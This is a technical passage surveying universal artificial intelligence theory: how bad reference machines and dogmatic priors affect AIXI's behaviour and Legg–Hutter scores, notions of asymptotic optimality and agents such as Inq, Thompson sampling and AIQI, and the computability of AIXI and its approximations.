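The dogmatic prior lets AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ as closely as we like. With the discount $0.95^k$, the rewards after cycle 90 carry less than 1 percent of the total weight. After every history of up to 90 cycles, $\xi$ gives $\pi$ a positive value, because some prior weight always remains on environments that give reward regardless of the agent's actions. There are finitely many such histories, so we can choose an $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. AIXI then copies $\pi$ for 90 cycles, and whatever it does later, its value in any environment differs from $\pi$'s by less than 0.01.

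If the agent's lifetime is finite, the copy can cover all of it, so for every deterministic policy, some universal prior makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones on every history it can produce. The indifference prior, by comparison, makes all policies optimal.

This means that the weakest sense of uniqueness from the first section, in which all ideal agents belong to one family, implies little about how they behave, because an agent can belong to the family whatever it does for any finite number of cycles. The family contains every policy that maximizes expected reward under some universal prior, including one that does nothing for its first million cycles and one that plays perfect chess for that long.

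### What happens to the Legg–Hutter score

A policy's Legg–Hutter score is the same as its value in the universal mixture:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi .$$

Each reference machine gives a different $\xi$ and therefore a different scale. No agent scores 0 or 1 on any of these scales, because every universal prior gives some weight to an environment that always gives reward 1 and to one that always gives reward 0. AIXI has the highest score on the scale that uses its own prior, and an agent that minimizes expected reward under that prior has the lowest. Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other.

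No computable policy reaches either end of the range of scores, but computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score that any policy attains. The proof uses a lookup table that lists what an uncomputable policy would do in each possible history of the first $k$ cycles. The computable policy follows the table for those cycles and can do anything after that. With the discount from before, 90 cycles are enough to get within 0.01 of the uncomputable policy's score. Even with only two possible percepts per cycle, the table would need about $10^{27}$ entries, so the theorem shows that such a policy exists but doesn't provide a way to build it.

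Three results about the scale follow.

On any Legg–Hutter scale, some AIXIs score close to the minimum. Some computable policy scores within 0.005 of the minimum, and a dogmatic prior can be built that keeps AIXI's value within 0.005 of that policy's value in every environment. AIXI with this prior therefore scores within 0.01 of the minimum, although it has the top score on the scale defined by its own prior.

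We can also keep AIXI fixed and change how the Legg–Hutter score weights environments. If AIXI's first action is $a_1$, we can define an environment that gives reward 0 forever after $a_1$ and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has weight 0.99 and the ordinary mixture has weight 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

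Finally, any computable policy can come within any chosen distance of the maximum Legg–Hutter score under a suitable dogmatic prior. The prior makes AIXI imitate the policy, and since AIXI has the maximum score under that prior, the policy scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter point out that the policy could be to do nothing.

A scale may also have a gap in the middle. If the environment that depends on the first action has a weight of 0.999, every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on whether its first action is the arbitrary one that this environment rewards. This is compatible with the lookup-table result, which concerns only scores that some policy attains. Leike's thesis adds that randomized policies fill the gap, since an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to follow AIXI or the reward minimizer scores halfway between them.

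The endpoint claim of Genewein and colleagues rests on an optimality proof that holds for every reference machine, but only if the agent and the scale use the same one. Each universal prior therefore has its own endpoint, and an agent at the endpoint of one scale may be near the bottom of another. Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Ten years later, Hutter and Leike concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

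### The reply that these machines are unnatural

Nobody would choose a machine like this by accident, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard their machines as unnatural. We could apply the previous section's test by requiring short compilers, this time in both directions between the machine and some ordinary machine $U$. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler lengths for both constructions.

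| Prior | Bits to run $U$'s programs on the bad machine | Bits to run the bad machine's programs on $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ + constant |
| Dogmatic | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + constant |

For a lifetime of a million cycles, constructing the indifference prior requires a million-bit mask, so a limit on compiler length would exclude this machine. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs a compiler of only 7 bits in one direction. In the other direction, the compiler's length depends mostly on the number of bits needed to describe the policy $\pi$, which is very small for "always do nothing".

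A length limit rules out some dogmatic priors. It excludes dogmas about policies that take a long program to describe, and it keeps $\varepsilon$ from being extremely small, so the agent won't keep following the policy at arbitrarily low rewards. But simple dogmas with a moderate $\varepsilon$ fit easily within the limit, and they are enough to make an agent pull one lever forever.

Leike describes a third machine that needs no extra bits to run $U$'s programs but still disables AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs a program only after finding a proof that the program never overstates the reward it will earn. Before it responds, Leike's machine spends some time searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it found one, it would print an impossibly high value. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one and behaves exactly like $U$. A proof that any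 program never overstates its reward on this machine would therefore also prove that the axioms are consistent, which by Gödel's theorem consistent axioms of this kind cannot do. AIXItl therefore never finds the proof it needs to run a program.

The better defense is that extreme dogmatism is unlikely in an ordinary programming language. Unless the language makes special provision for it, a program that punishes every departure from $\pi$ has to contain $\pi$ and a test for departures. It will usually be longer than the same program without the punishment, and so start with less weight, whereas the dogmatic prior favors the punishing program by a hundred to one. Two ordinary languages can still lead to different behavior, because when the expected rewards of the agent's options are close, a difference of a few bits in program length can reverse its choice.

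*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a minimal "Schelling point" machine, one that people would pick because they expect others to pick it too. Individuals could still use their preferred languages by supplying interpreters as part of a personal extra input. It claims that the exact choice of common machine then matters little, provided that the machine has short interpreters for certain programs used in the proofs. But those proofs are about prediction. An agent's personal input could contain an interpreter for the dogmatic machine, so agreeing on the common machine wouldn't settle how the agent acts.

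Averaging over machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies predictors that average over all universal machines and proves that they form exactly the same class as ordinary universal mixtures. An average needs weights, and an agent that puts 99 percent of the weight on a dogmatic machine starts out nearly as dogmatic as one that uses only that machine.

Some designers want a pessimistic prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for a very large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from anything new, so it avoids untested schemes. To keep it from getting stuck, it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times. The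 chance of a random handover in cycle $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, or 10 percent in cycle 1,000 and 1 percent in cycle 1,000,000. The mentors try things that the agent would not. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor in almost every cycle. They also warn that a prior can steer AIXI either into traps or away from them. Their design therefore relies on a deliberately chosen prior for caution and adds a source of exploration that doesn't depend on that prior.

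### What survives

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions an earlier conjecture that AIXI almost surely learns to act optimally in every computable environment, and cites the dogmatic prior as a notable counterexample. Three narrower guarantees still hold.

The first is on-policy value convergence, meaning that an agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. This also holds under a dogmatic prior, where it helps keep the agent following the dogma. If the true value of obeying is 0.02, the agent's estimate converges to 0.02, which is above the 0.01 threshold at which it would consider disobeying.

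The second guarantee concerns prediction tasks with a horizon of one, in which the agent cares only about the reward for its current answer. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at these tasks, and they explain that such an agent is too shortsighted for the threat of hell to deter it. That explanation is incomplete, because the punishing environment also withholds the reward for the very answer that departs from the prescribed policy. For a deterministic computable sequence, on-policy convergence completes the explanation. The true environment's weight never falls below its initial value $w$, so the correct answer always has an expected reward of at least $w$. If the agent kept giving wrong answers forever, its expected reward for them would approach their true reward of zero and drop below $w$, and the agent would switch. A long horizon removes this protection, because the policy that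 gets every third bit right earns an average reward of 1/3 even when its next answer is wrong.

The argument doesn't carry over to random sequences. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.7, and the agent has a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for always answering 0. Answering 0 earns 0.3 on average, while the agent still expects at most 0.0099 from answering 1. Once its estimate for answering 0 has settled near 0.3, the agent keeps giving that answer even with a horizon of one.

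The third guarantee covers worlds in which no mistake is permanent. In a Markov decision process, the next observation, or state, depends only on the current one and the action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that a Bayesian agent that considers only ergodic processes earns nearly the best possible average reward over a long enough lifetime, whatever positive weights it initially gives them.

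The proof begins with a simple explorer that acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ cycles and then uses what it has learned. In a life of a million cycles it explores for 10,000, or 1 percent of the time, and its estimates have errors on the order of 1 percent as well. Both losses shrink as $m$ grows. The Bayesian agent has the highest average value over the whole class, so its average shortfall from the best possible value cannot exceed the explorer's. Its shortfall in the true environment $\mu$, multiplied by the weight $w_\mu$, is one term of that average:

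$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\mu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\nu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - V^{\text{explorer}}_\nu) .$$

If we divide the values by $m$ to get averages per cycle, the right side goes to zero as $m$ grows, and so does the agent's average shortfall in the true environment. A small $w_\mu$ can delay this for a very long time but can't prevent it.

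With discounted rewards, the theorem requires a horizon that keeps growing, as it does with weights of $1/k^2$ but not with geometric weights such as $0.95^k$. An ergodic process can punish a departure with 100 cycles of zero reward and then let the agent recover. Under the geometric weights, rewards after those 100 cycles make up only about 0.6 percent of the total, so the agent treats a temporary punishment almost as if it were permanent. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can then keep the agent from ever departing from the prescribed policy. With a growing horizon, the effect of any punishment of fixed length eventually becomes negligible.

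The theorem also requires the agent's hypotheses to be ergodic, not just its actual environment. AIXI's universal prior gives weight to every computable environment, including those where one wrong action means low reward forever, so AIXI can remain stuck even in a world where every mistake is reversible.

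## Optimality standards that do not depend on the prior

Each universal prior has its own best agent, so a standard that singles out one agent can't depend on a prior. No policy can meet the most ambitious such standard, which is to do as well as possible in every environment. Suppose the first lever an agent pulls determines whether its reward is 1 forever or 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which lever is the good one, it can't be sure of choosing correctly.

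### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that only compares policies with each other. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, but this does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that every policy, including one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal over all computable environments.

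To see why, suppose that a rival does at least as well as policy $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two policies must act differently after some history that is possible under both, say in cycle $k$. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$, which replays the percepts of that history whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes $\pi$'s action in cycle $k$, the reward is 1 forever, and otherwise it is 0 forever. Both policies earn the same rewards before cycle $k$, but from then on $\pi$ earns 1 in every cycle and the rival earns 0. So the rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. With the discount $0.95^k$ and policies that differ in cycle 10, $\pi$'s value is 0.63 higher than the rival's on a scale from 0 to 1.

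The buddy environment contains only a finite list of percepts and one action, so it is computable even if $\pi$ is not. It has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments too.

Giving some environments more weight than others would break the tie, but those weights are a prior. "Balanced" Pareto optimality, which requires the highest weighted average, is the same as having a maximal Legg–Hutter score.

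### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, instead ask whether an agent eventually learns to act as well as possible. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best value that any policy could attain in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0$$

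with probability one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the agent's life so far goes to zero.

Suppose a left lever always pays 0.5 and a right lever always pays 1. An agent that pulls left in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and right otherwise, is weakly optimal because the fraction of cycles in which it makes a mistake goes to zero. It is not strongly optimal, since with the discount $0.95^k$ the gap between the optimal value and its own rises to at least 0.025 before each mistake. If the agent instead pulls left with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$, it still makes infinitely many mistakes, but the gap goes to zero because the probability of a mistake in any given cycle shrinks to zero over time.

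Both definitions compare the agent with the best any policy could do from the agent's current situation. Once an agent has fallen into a trap that gives no reward whatever it does, no policy could do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable for learning agents in worlds where mistakes can be irreversible.

### How AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. The proof works for every universal prior, so it does not depend on an odd reference machine, as the dogmatic prior does.

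In Orseau's environment, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and an exploratory action leads to a long run of zero rewards. The later the agent explores, the longer this run is, so the agent's value after exploring in cycle $t$ is at most $1/t$.

1. Suppose AIXI explores infinitely often. Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so at the moments when it explores, the estimate must approach zero.
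2. The true environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls below the initial weight $w$. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 there, and AIXI therefore always expects at least $w/2$ from playing safe.
3. At some point exploring looks worse than $w/2$, so AIXI stops exploring, which contradicts the first step.

A second environment is identical to the first until AIXI has explored for the last time, after which the exploratory action gives a reward of 1. AIXI receives the same percepts as in the first environment, so it still receives 1/2 when it could get 1.

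Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through a small example. One lever always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the possibility that the second lever never starts paying and spreads the rest over all possible starting cycles, with less weight on later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9. In the first cycle, trying the second lever is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the lever in cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try at any later time is then worth at most

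$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from playing safe. The agent never touches the lever again, even if it starts paying in cycle 101. This is sensible behavior given the agent's prior, and there is nothing perverse about the prior.

### What no deterministic agent can do

Adding exploration to AIXI doesn't automatically solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

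The proof uses an environment in which "up" gives reward 1/2 and "down" gives reward 0. A strongly optimal policy may still play down occasionally, but after some cycle $T$ it can't play down for long stretches, because each would bring its value noticeably below the optimum. With the discount $0.95^k$, a stretch of six cycles is long enough for the proof. A second environment is identical except that, after cycle $T$, the sixth down in a row gives reward 1, and so does every later down. The policy never plays down six times in a row after $T$, so it never discovers the change and gets at most 1/2. Switching to down for good would have a value of about 0.77.

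No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal. If we can compute a policy's next action, we can also compute an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

Under some discounts, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, even an uncomputable one. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent of age $t$ places half of its remaining weight on rewards after cycle $2t$. It may therefore be worth working without reward for another $t$ cycles, and the agent can find out only by trying. An agent that keeps running such tests loses a fixed share of its average value, but one that stops can be in an environment where the next test would have succeeded. A growing horizon helped Bayesian agents learn in ergodic processes in the previous section, but it hinders learning over all computable environments.

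With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter do find a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle $n$ it also starts, with probability $1/n$, a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log n$ cycles. The bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million cycles. But they eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so the random actions will sooner or later happen to follow the plan that exposes a wrong hypothesis.

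### BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq

Later agents explore more selectively. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced, normally acts like AIXI. When the amount it expects to learn by exploring exceeds a threshold, it spends a whole horizon on the actions it expects to change its beliefs most. The threshold falls over time, but exploration still becomes rarer because there is only a finite amount to learn. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows slowly enough.

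Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, according to the agent's current weights, acts optimally for that environment for one horizon, and then draws again. In the two-lever example, suppose the agent has not tried the second lever since the failure in cycle 100. By cycle 1,000, each draw has about a 0.9 percent chance of picking a hypothesis under which the lever has started giving reward, in which case the agent tries it. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero in every computable environment. But the actual gap can keep reappearing, though less and less often, so Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal.

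*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, the "inquisitive reinforcement learner", which was the first agent to reach the strong standard. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each planned to yield as much information as possible. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step, up to a maximum probability of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. It decides afresh at each step because, if it committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would collapse every time it began one.

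The 2011 theorem does not apply to Inq because Inq randomizes. The theorem concerns deterministic policies, which give a single action for each history, and its proof needs a cycle $T$ after which the policy never again plays down six times in a row. Inq has no such cycle because it never stops exploring for good in that environment, even though its probability of exploring goes to zero. *Bad Universal Priors* had listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem, but Inq shows that it is impossible only for deterministic policies.

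The positive result has conditions of its own:

- The horizon must stay bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.
- The true environment must have positive prior weight.
- The prior must have finite entropy, which roughly means that the agent expects to need only finitely many bits to identify its environment. Inq gets this by using weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$, which fall slightly faster than the usual $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

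The guarantee holds for any prior that meets these conditions, so it does not depend on the reference machine, although the time until Inq performs well does. Inq is also necessarily uncomputable, because the argument against computable policies extends to randomized ones.

Cohen and colleagues tested simplified versions in small grid worlds where nothing could harm the agent and its task was to find a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10×10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20×20 grid, Inq and BayesExp beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent often sampled a world whose rewarding cell lay beyond its six-step planning horizon and then moved at random.

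### The price of trying everything

In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The proof relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1.

Suppose an agent tries an action only ten times in a situation that keeps recurring. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt, which brings maximal reward forever. An agent that never makes the eleventh attempt acts suboptimally in that environment, so it is not strongly optimal. A similar argument applies to weakly optimal agents when the situation recurs in a fixed share of cycles.

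If a plan has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and at most a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000. Strong optimality therefore implies that, with probability one, the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops having recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because they reason that a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

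"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word. An agent can lose the opportunity to destroy itself because it has lost its abilities or because somebody has permanently removed the danger, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the two. It also gives no time limit. Still, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything even without the No Heaven assumption, and the result makes AIXI's failure to explore look more prudent. Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor does. This guarantee is safer, but it depends on the mentor instead of a prior.

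### An agent without a model of its environment

All these agents weigh hypotheses about their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that an agent can do without such hypotheses. For each available action, their agent, AIQI, predicts the discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action and then continues to follow its own policy. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. It never plans ahead. As its predictions improve, it makes better choices, and it then learns to predict the results of those choices.

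Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's gap eventually stays below any tolerance $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, their theorem requires random actions in at most 1 cycle in 2,000 and predictions that cover 149 cycles. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the hypotheses about future rewards include the correct one. Which hypothesis is correct depends on AIQI's own behavior, and so on the predictions themselves. A reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device, can satisfy this condition.

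AIQI's value also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value under any universal mixture of the same environments, when we measure both from AIQI's own history. This holds even for a dogmatic mixture, because AIQI's random actions eventually test the dogma.

AIQI and AIXI can still behave differently after the same history. Suppose that going left and then pressing a button gives a reward of 1, going right gives 0.5, and an earlier controller always went left without pressing the button. If AIQI takes over with that controller's history, it can learn that going left gives no reward and go right. An AIXI that knows what the button does would go left and press it. Kim and Lee prove that such failures occur even in classes of environments where AIXI would succeed.

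Exploration is still dangerous. If AIQI always has two actions and one is fatal, random exploration at the rate above picks the fatal one about once every 4,000 cycles.

### Many agents meet the same standard

Every policy is Pareto optimal, and which agent has the highest Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of prior. Asymptotic optimality is a better standard because it rules out AIXI and every other Bayes-optimal agent without referring to a particular prior. However, many agents satisfy it.

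An agent can follow any policy for the first million cycles, then start Inq from scratch, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. What remains of a computable environment after a million cycles is itself a computable environment, so Inq learns to act optimally in it.

These agents need not even earn similar rewards. In the environment where the first lever decides everything, one of them may pull the left lever and receive 1 forever while another pulls the right lever and receives 0 forever. Both have a gap of zero from the second cycle on. If every mistake were reversible, all asymptotically optimal agents would earn the same average reward in the long run under a suitable discount, though they could still earn it in different ways.

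## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what approximations converge to

No computable policy is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, because an environment can compute the policy's next action and reward a different one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same argument against predictors in 1963. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to reduce inductive reasoning to formal rules, but the argument applies to every candidate for an ideal predictor, including the one inside AIXI.

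### Putnam's argument

Putnam required a universal prediction method to be computable and to eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method meets both requirements.

Suppose $p$ is a computable predictor. We can build a sequence one bit at a time by running $p$ on the bits so far and adding the bit to which $p$ assigns the lower probability, or a 1 if both bits get 50 percent. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. But $p$ never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50 percent, so its forecasts never converge to the truth. Its log loss is at least one bit per symbol, while a predictor that runs the procedure has zero loss.

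Carnap's rule with $\lambda = 2$, for example, gives a one the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ symbols. To defeat it, we choose whichever bit it gives the lower probability, and choose 1 if they are tied. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then gives another one a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings it back to 1/2, so the third bit is 1, and the sequence continues in the simple alternating pattern 101010…. We could add a test for alternating bits, but the improved rule would be another computable predictor, and another sequence would defeat it.

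A Bayesian mixture of all computable probability distributions learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it. Computing it would require listing its hypotheses while leaving out every program that prints a few symbols and then runs forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs.

### Programs that stop printing

Solomonoff's solution was to leave these programs in, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. Allowing programs that may run forever is also what makes universal Turing machines possible. Suppose a computable function $f(i,x)$ could imitate every computable function that always returns an answer, where $i$ is the number of the function. Then $g(x) = f(x,x)+1$ would also always return an answer, but it would differ from every function number $i$ at input $i$, so $f$ could not imitate it. If functions may run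 forever, the contradiction disappears, because $f(x,x)$ may have no value to add 1 to.

The drawback for predictors is that they may be semimeasures, which can give the continuations of a sequence less total probability than the sequence itself. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example. With probability 1/2 no symbol ever arrives, and otherwise the symbols are fair coin flips. The first symbol is then 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, so the two probabilities add up to only 1/2.

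Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which means that we can compute approximations that approach it from below. We run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to the total once its output begins with $x$. The total never falls and it tends to $M(x)$, but we never know how much is left to add. Unlike the class of computable distributions, the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a universal mixture of its members.

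Sterkenburg argues that this does not rescue the predictor. The forecast that the next bit will be a one is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. Both numbers rise during the computation, so their ratio can go up and down. A variant of Putnam's argument shows that no cleverer method approximates the forecasts from below:

1. Suppose one did. Feed the predictor ones until the rising approximation for another one passes 50 percent. This must happen, because endless ones are a computable sequence and the predictor learns all of those.
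2. Now add a zero, and go back to feeding ones until the approximation passes 50 percent again.
3. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor expects a one every time a zero arrives, and there are infinitely many zeros. So it fails on a computable sequence after all.

The missing probability also needs an interpretation, and Wyeth and Hutter describe two. It may be the chance that the world ends, which for an agent means death, or reflect ignorance about how the sequence continues. The choice can change what an agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights of $2^{-t}$, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If we instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, as Solomonoff proposed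 for prediction, the risky policy is worth 2 and becomes the better one. Defining AIXI therefore requires another choice, besides the reference machine, that cannot be made on mathematical grounds alone.

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so it meets Putnam's first requirement, but it fails the second because its forecasts are not computable. Sterkenburg objects that if we give up on computable forecasts, the plain mixture of computable distributions also meets the first requirement, is simpler, and has probabilities that sum to one.

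### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some uncomputable functions are limit computable, meaning that some algorithm's successive answers converge to the function's value. For example, an algorithm can guess whether a given program ever halts by answering "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always right. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit computable functions as ones we can approximate to arbitrary but unknown precision. Some reflective oracles are limit computable.

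The approximation's precision stays unknown because a "no" might still change to a "yes". *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no general procedure can identify a stage after which such a computation's answer no longer changes, even when the answer changes at most once.

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems into levels by how uncomputable they are. The computable functions form $\Delta_1$, the lowest level. The limit-computable functions form $\Delta_2$, the highest level that an ordinary computer can approximate. $\Delta_3$ contains what a computer could approximate if it had an oracle that decides whether any given program halts, and each further level needs a stronger oracle. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) locates AIXI and its relatives in this hierarchy.

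| Object | Level |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's probability of a string | lower semicomputable, not computable |
| Solomonoff's forecast of the next symbol | limit computable, not semicomputable |
| Optimal policy in a known computable environment | limit computable; computable within any tolerance $\varepsilon$ |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$ of the best value | limit computable; not computable for some reference machines |
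| AIXI exactly | not computable for any reference machine; at most $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$, on an older definition of value | at most $\Delta_3$; not limit computable for some reference machines |

AIXI is uncomputable. If it were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts like AIXI and a reward of 1 forever after its first departure. As in Orseau's proof, AIXI's estimate of its own future reward in this environment would fall toward the true value, 0, while its estimate of the reward from departing would never fall below the environment's initial weight. AIXI would eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

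The last row of the table concerns Hutter's original definition for an agent with no fixed lifetime, which counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives 0.01 in a world that continues but gives no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent prefers the second action. For this version, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which no algorithm's successive outputs converge to AIXI's actions, or even to nearly optimal ones. Counting every reward as it arrives fixes the agent's preference and lowers the level of uncomputability. The paper's abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but its theorems leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable under the revised definition.

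### What an approximation settles on

Exact ties are the remaining obstacle. Suppose two levers are both worth 0.5. An algorithm's estimates might be 0.49 for the left lever and 0.48 for the right, then 0.493 and 0.496, then 0.498 and 0.497. Both estimates converge to 0.5, but which one is higher may keep changing forever. An algorithm that always picks the lever with the higher estimate would then never settle on one.

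With a tolerance, the algorithm can keep its current action until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly settled, an equally good action can no longer exceed the current one by that margin, so the choice stops changing. Leike and Hutter note that the tolerance can shrink toward zero over time, so the agent's value converges to the best value under its prior.

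The approximation's actions need not converge to those of any other agent. If one lever is worth 0.500, the other 0.495 and the tolerance is 0.01, either lever is acceptable, and the algorithm's final choice depends on where it started and how large its margin is. Two agents that choose different levers then have different histories, so they may learn different things. Many policies therefore count as near-optimal AIXI, even after we fix the reference machine, the discount and the interpretation of missing probability.

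Agents that are not Bayes-optimal can also be limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. An algorithm that keeps improving can therefore converge to an ideal other than AIXI.

### AIXItl

AIXItl, which Hutter proposed together with AIXI, avoids computing a limit by considering only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program must output an action and a claim about how much reward it will earn.

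1. Before its life begins, AIXItl writes out every string up to a fixed proof length $n$ and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never claims too much. It keeps the programs with such a proof.
2. In every cycle, it runs all of these programs on the history so far, for at most $t$ steps each.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

The proofs prevent a program from being selected because it overstates its expected reward. Hutter gives the computation time as proportional to $n^2 2^n$ for the preparation and $t\,2^l$ for each cycle. With programs of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, a cycle takes on the order of $10^{30}$ times as long as running one program. Hutter later conceded that blind exhaustive search is worse than human thinking in computing time, though not in the quality of the resulting actions.

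That defense assumes that good programs have proofs. AIXItl values programs by a universal mixture, so it depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does. It also excludes every program whose claims cannot be proved in its formal system, which works much like a prior over policies. Increasing $t$, $l$ or $n$ doesn't remove this exclusion, because some true claims have no proof of any length in a given system. Hutter expected AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense". Leike objects that it need not, and calls AIXItl needlessly complicated. Stopping the limit computation of near-optimal AIXI after a fixed time also gives a computable agent, which does converge as that time increases.

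### MC-AIXI-CTW

Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer (*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). It replaces the mixture of all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, and replaces the full search through possible futures with Monte Carlo sampling.

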